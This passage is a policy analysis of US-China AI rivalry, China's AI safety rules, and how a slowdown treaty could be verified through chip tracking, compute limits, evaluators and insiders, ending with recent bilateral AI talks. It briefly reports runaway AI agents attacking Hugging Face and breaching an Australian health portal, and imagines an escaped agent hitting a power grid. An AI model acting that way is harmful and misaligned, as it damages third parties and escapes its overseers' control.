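Others see China as more ambitious. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable AI systems and argues that the Communist Party treats these systems as instruments of great-power competition. In April 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed the technology contest between great powers among six kinds of threat to China, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). In September he wrote that AI had become the main arena of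 global technological competition. At least one large Chinese company, Alibaba, wants superintelligence, which its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the ultimate goal in September 2025.

This is good evidence that China is competing hard in AI, but weaker evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. A government might think AI is essential to its power and still expect that power to come from better factories, drones and surveillance. A company may also have ambitions that its government doesn't share, even in China.

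China's shortage of chips makes its intentions harder to read. Even a government that badly wanted superintelligence might concentrate on adoption for now, because it could not win a contest of computing power, and it would then look much like a government with no interest in superintelligence. If China had many more chips, the way it used them might reveal its aim. It would probably put them into a few enormous projects if it wanted superintelligence, or spread them among businesses and public services if it wanted adoption.

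Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. If an American president says that whoever wins AI wins everything, Chinese officials gain a reason to ask for more money and fewer limits.

### How careful China has been

China introduced compulsory checks on AI before the United States had even a voluntary framework. Companies must pass a government security review and register before they launch a public AI service (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). But the early Chinese rules were mainly about political control. They apply to services offered to the public, so a lab could develop a dangerous model and use it internally without the same review.

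Chinese officials have gradually paid more attention to technical safety. For years senior leaders called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that they seemed to mean national security and state control more than technical safety. It saw the first hint of a change in September 2021, when the science ministry's expert committee issued ethical guidelines. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. In September China's internet regulator named loss of control as a core risk in a new framework that companies do not have to follow.

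Kyle Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China was watching runaway AI incidents in the United States very closely, including the attack on Hugging Face. So an American accident may have done more than American warnings to make China careful.

In China, AI safety research and company practice have not improved equally. The Korea Times cites a 2026 report by Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China. According to the report, the number of papers Chinese researchers published each month on the safety of leading AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the previous year. Anthropic's earlier count of 3 out of 13 covered a different group of labs, so the two figures do not show that reporting has improved. The number of papers is also a weak measure of safety, because labs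 can ignore what researchers publish.

Chen's September article is among the most detailed official accounts of how China sees the dangers of AI. He listed six main risks, beginning with the threat to the country's political system from people who use AI to spread rumors and stir up conflict. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. In Cowhig's translation, he called innovation the main driving force of AI policy and security its "baseline requirement".

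An article by Chen, China's intelligence chief, did not mention the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks it shows that Beijing sees AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian mission, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026).

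If Gao is right, rivalry has affected the two governments in similar ways. American officials worry about foreign hackers with powerful AI, and Chinese officials worry about American models and foreign propaganda. Both governments therefore have a reason to be more careful with AI that an enemy could use against them. This caution does much less to stop a Chinese or American lab from losing control of its own system, because the danger then comes from a project the government may depend on.

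It is harder to show that rivalry has made Chinese labs less careful. Testing takes computing power, and American export controls limit how much these labs have, so the controls might reduce safety work in China as well as slow progress. But Chinese labs also compete with each other for customers, and many published little about safety when the government did not publicly require it. Commercial pressure and weak reporting rules might fully explain why half of the leading developers in Concordia's report published no safety results with their models.

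## Whether rival states could agree to restraint and check it

If the United States and China agreed to develop AI more slowly, each would need to catch the other cheating before the cheater got far ahead. How hard this is depends on what they limit. Inspectors can count chips and data centers, which are large and expensive, but engineers and soldiers can easily hide what they do with software.

### Chips and training runs

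Leading AI models need tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, and only a few factories can make the best ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would therefore limit the computation in a training run and enforce the limit by tracking chips. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and put any cluster larger than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under supervision. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban training a new model with that much computation.

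The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to train a model. It assumes that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 1 month |

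Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit on computation, so the treaty doesn't need to cover groups that small. But 10,000 chips would pass the limit in three days, probably before inspectors noticed the run, so they would have to find the chips rather than the run.

Rival states could record serial numbers as chips left the factory and later ask to see a random sample. If 1% of a country's declared chips had gone missing, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A country could cheat by using unlisted chips that it had smuggled in or bought before the counting began. It could also report working chips as broken. Regular inspections might catch missing chips within months, but undeclared ones could stay hidden for years.

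Power use would be the best clue to a secret data center. A site with 100,000 chips uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and a rival would probably notice its power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images during construction. A site with 10,000 chips uses no more power than many factories, so a government could hide it inside one. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder limit on how many gigawatts of new data centers each country may build. Much of the checking could be done by satellite, but the same gigawatts would allow more computing every time chips became more efficient.

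The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much fuller agreement called Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, argues the plan could work because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. The monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

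The missing 1% could still be a lot of chips. If the world had 20 million chips like the H100, 1% would be 200,000, and a government with all of them could do a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Kokotajlo's answer is that a secret project this small could not keep up with the open ones. That is reassuring if the danger is one country getting far ahead, but less so if a fixed amount of computing power is enough to build an AI nobody can control.

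Better algorithms make this problem worse. If better software keeps doubling what developers get from the same chips every six months, as Forethought estimates it recently has, then in three years the same run will need only one sixty-fourth of the computation. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could then do in about 16 months what takes 10,000 chips ten months today. A treaty could lower its limits every year, but the limits would eventually cover ordinary computers. It could also restrict research on algorithms, as the draft treaty does, and a limit on computing power would slow that research somewhat because new algorithms need large experiments. Plan A assumes, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), that it will be about ten years before anyone can build dangerous AI on hardware that is impossible to track, and the whole plan depends on that guess.

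### Automated research

A limit on training runs would not stop a lab from putting thousands of AI agents to work on better algorithms. Aditya Sinha observes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that, from outside, a data center where AI is building its successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Kokotajlo suggests requiring labs to spend 80% of their computing power on customers and only 20% on research. He also wants engineers to develop equipment that lets a data center run models but not train them. But an agent doing research is a running model, so this equipment would not stop it. Inspectors would need to see what the agents were working on, which would expose a company's secrets to them.

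In his September essay, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, and calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access in October. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Sinha replies that a government employs its bank examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and keeps a narrow power to redact what METR publishes. Beijing would have even more reason to doubt such evaluators, and would probably want its own inspectors.

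Inspectors would also need something they could measure. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic supports him. It ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times, which was too wide to show whether the company would have broken a hypothetical treaty that allowed twice the old pace.

A waiting period would be easier to check. In November Amodei proposed that a lab with a much stronger model should wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. An evaluator would only have to find out whether the lab's researchers were using the new model. A lab could still dodge the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much stronger".

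A state that cheated on research limits would gain an advantage faster than one that hoarded chips, because a few unnoticed months of fully automated research could produce as much progress as years of ordinary research.

### Military uses

A promise to keep people in charge of weapons may be impossible to check from outside. A drone that waits for a human order looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software an hour after inspectors leave. The other side might learn the truth only in a war, if at all.

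It is also unclear what counts as human control. In the war with Iran, American forces carried out a strike about every four and a half minutes on average. At that pace, an officer could approve every strike on an AI system's list without examining any of them closely. Agreements on military AI therefore give a rival very little assurance, though they can still be useful because they define what a country's own officers may build.

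### Insiders and spies

Technical checks cannot find everything, so states would also rely on insiders to reveal secret projects. If 200 people knew about a project and each had a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. AI that replaces researchers makes cheating easier to hide because fewer people have to know about it.

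The Soviet Union kept a much larger secret. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then built an enormous program to make them. Western governments understood the program's scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In biological research, as in AI research, the same laboratories can do both harmless and forbidden work.

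Insiders would also be more likely to expose American violations than Chinese ones. American AI employees resign in public and sign open letters, while a Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would risk a long prison sentence. The United States would therefore have to depend more on spies and hackers. They might find a large Chinese project within months, but a government can seldom show its evidence without revealing how it was obtained.

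### What the proposals ask of China

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone who doubts that China would ever agree to slow down could still sign it, because the tools have to exist before anyone can use them. Some critics suspect the signatories of hyping their products or wanting rules that shut out competitors. O'Callahan (2026) answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that all the signatories he knows are sincere.

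IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. The work would have to start soon. The AI Futures Project expects the verification technology to take one to two years to develop, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028. If engineers began in January 2027, they might finish between January 2028 and January 2029, just after the forecast date.

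Amodei's plan for China has four levels. The United States and China would first ban AI help with biological weapons, then require tests of powerful models before release. Later they might agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. The last level is a full pause, which he considers unlikely because it would be hard to verify, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its chip controls and try to widen its lead over three to five years, which he thinks would leave more room to negotiate limits. His November proposals are for American legislation and include no new requests of China.

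Plan A would require much more, but from both the United States and China. They would publish the research done in their leading training centers, let other countries catch up, and stop development for years once AI could outperform the best human experts. They would also make the arrangement reversible, so that each side could destroy the other's new chips without bombing its territory if the agreement collapsed. The United States might build its new data centers in Mongolia and China might build in Canada, or each might give the other a switch to disable them. Sabotage would then follow an agreed procedure, whereas MAIM leaves it to hackers and missiles.

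The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion is beginning. When the sign appeared, development would pause briefly while countries held a global convention to write treaties.

| Proposal | What China would do | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet, beyond joining work on the tools | Support that work |
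| Amodei | Ban AI help with biological weapons, test models, and perhaps limit self-improvement later | The same, while keeping chip controls |
| Draft treaty | Give up large training runs and dangerous research | The same |
| Plan A | Declare its chips, publish its leading research and let its rival disable new data centers | The same |
| MacAskill's convention | Join the convention when an intelligence explosion begins | Pause briefly and join |

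Amodei's first steps are the easiest for China to accept, since a disease made with AI could kill Chinese people too. His later steps would ask China to slow down while the United States kept it short of chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. Amodei's proposal would do little to change that view.

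Sinha cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader would pause but the follower would use the pause to catch up. This problem goes away in the model when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic might do more to bring China to an agreement than another export rule.

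China has some bargaining power. American weapons depend on its rare earths and American data centers depend on its components, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains. The United States therefore cannot rely on pressure alone to get China to sign an agreement.

MacAskill's convention requires the least in advance, but someone would have to recognize the sign when it came. Governments would also have very little time to negotiate, and they would be doing so when the leading state had the most to lose by stopping.

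### Would the leader sign, and would either side stay in?

David Sacks and other opponents of a slowdown object that nobody could verify China's commitments. They are right about military uses and mostly right about a speed limit on research, but wrong about large data centers, which satellites can find. Sacks also argues that American labs can slow down without anyone's permission and are already liable for the harm their products do. Sinha answers that the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a company that was not OpenAI's customer, and that courts act only after the damage is done. American courts would also have little power over a Chinese lab.

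Pimpale raises a different problem, which is that the leading state gains little by signing. If the United States expected AI to let it disarm China within a few years, an agreement would require it to give up that advantage in return for only protection from a weaker rival. This argument is convincing if the leading state is confident that it can control its AI. If it thinks the chance of losing control is 10% or more, it may gain a great deal from an agreement, because it is the state most likely to build the dangerous system first. It also cannot know how long its lead will last.

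The leading state might slow down without an agreement. mtslive suggests in *America First* that the United States could slow down because no other country can produce a frontier model. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own labs first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on copying American progress. Amodei disagrees and says American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese labs are free to advance. If China depends on copying, a slower United States would let China catch up but not get far ahead. But Chinese labs also do original research, and nobody knows how fast they would progress without an American model to copy.

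In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the idea that Plan A needs no trust. Each government would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and believe that the other was not using inspections to spy. Many of the systems needed do not exist yet. Friedman also points out that verification can reveal a broken promise but cannot give a state a reason to keep its promise when its leaders or relative power change.

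Plan A's switches give both sides a good reason to stay in, since a state that left would lose its newest data centers. But if American hospitals and banks came to run on those data centers, China could threaten to shut them down during a dispute over Taiwan, and the United States could do the same to China. The project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

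### Two nuclear precedents

In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, its envoy Bernard Baruch offered to give up the American bombs once international controls were working. Under his plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, and no country could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed that all countries ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterward. Neither country would go first, and the Soviet Union also did not want foreign inspectors and was already working on its own bomb. The plan had failed by the end of the year.

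The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went much better. It banned a whole class of missiles, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. The Soviet Union signed even though it had more missiles, partly because it feared the American ones in West Germany, which could hit Soviet targets within minutes. That is some evidence against Pimpale's objection, but neither side was giving up a chance to dominate the other, as Aschenbrenner argued about Cold War arms control.

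Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it. Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Inspectors could monitor a chip factory in a similar way. The missile inspectors left in 2001, as the treaty had planned, and Russia later began testing a new cruise missile. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew.

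AI is harder to give up than a missile, because a crushed missile is gone, while a finished AI model fits on a few disk drives that anyone could hide in a desk. An agreement is therefore much easier to check if states make it before they build the system they want to prevent.

### The talks so far

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva the following May, but the meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and soon turned the discussion to export controls.

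In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their statements. The agreement covers only that decision, so it still allows AI to analyze warnings or recommend targets. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the agreement.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by stability, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

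Suspicion continued over the summer. Chinese commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). But Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, had warned that China might use its position behind the United States to win concessions.

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House added that the dialogue would next meet by November and that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Nobody had said what kind of incident would require a call, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

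Experts who spoke to VOA suggested which incidents the two countries might report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would include an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, because it can't pass on what it doesn't know. Even though Australia is an American ally, its government did not hear until September that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health data portal in June.

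A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the US defense secretary. The AI channel could still help prevent a dangerous mistake. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid, for instance, the channel could be used to keep Beijing from taking the attack for an act of war. But the channel does not limit what either country builds.

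On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control.

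The next day, Bessent went further and told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account contains no such agreement, so for now the only source for it is one American official. Bessent also spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions, which could leave out a single drone strike.

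If the two governments did agree to this, a joint text would settle what they meant. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
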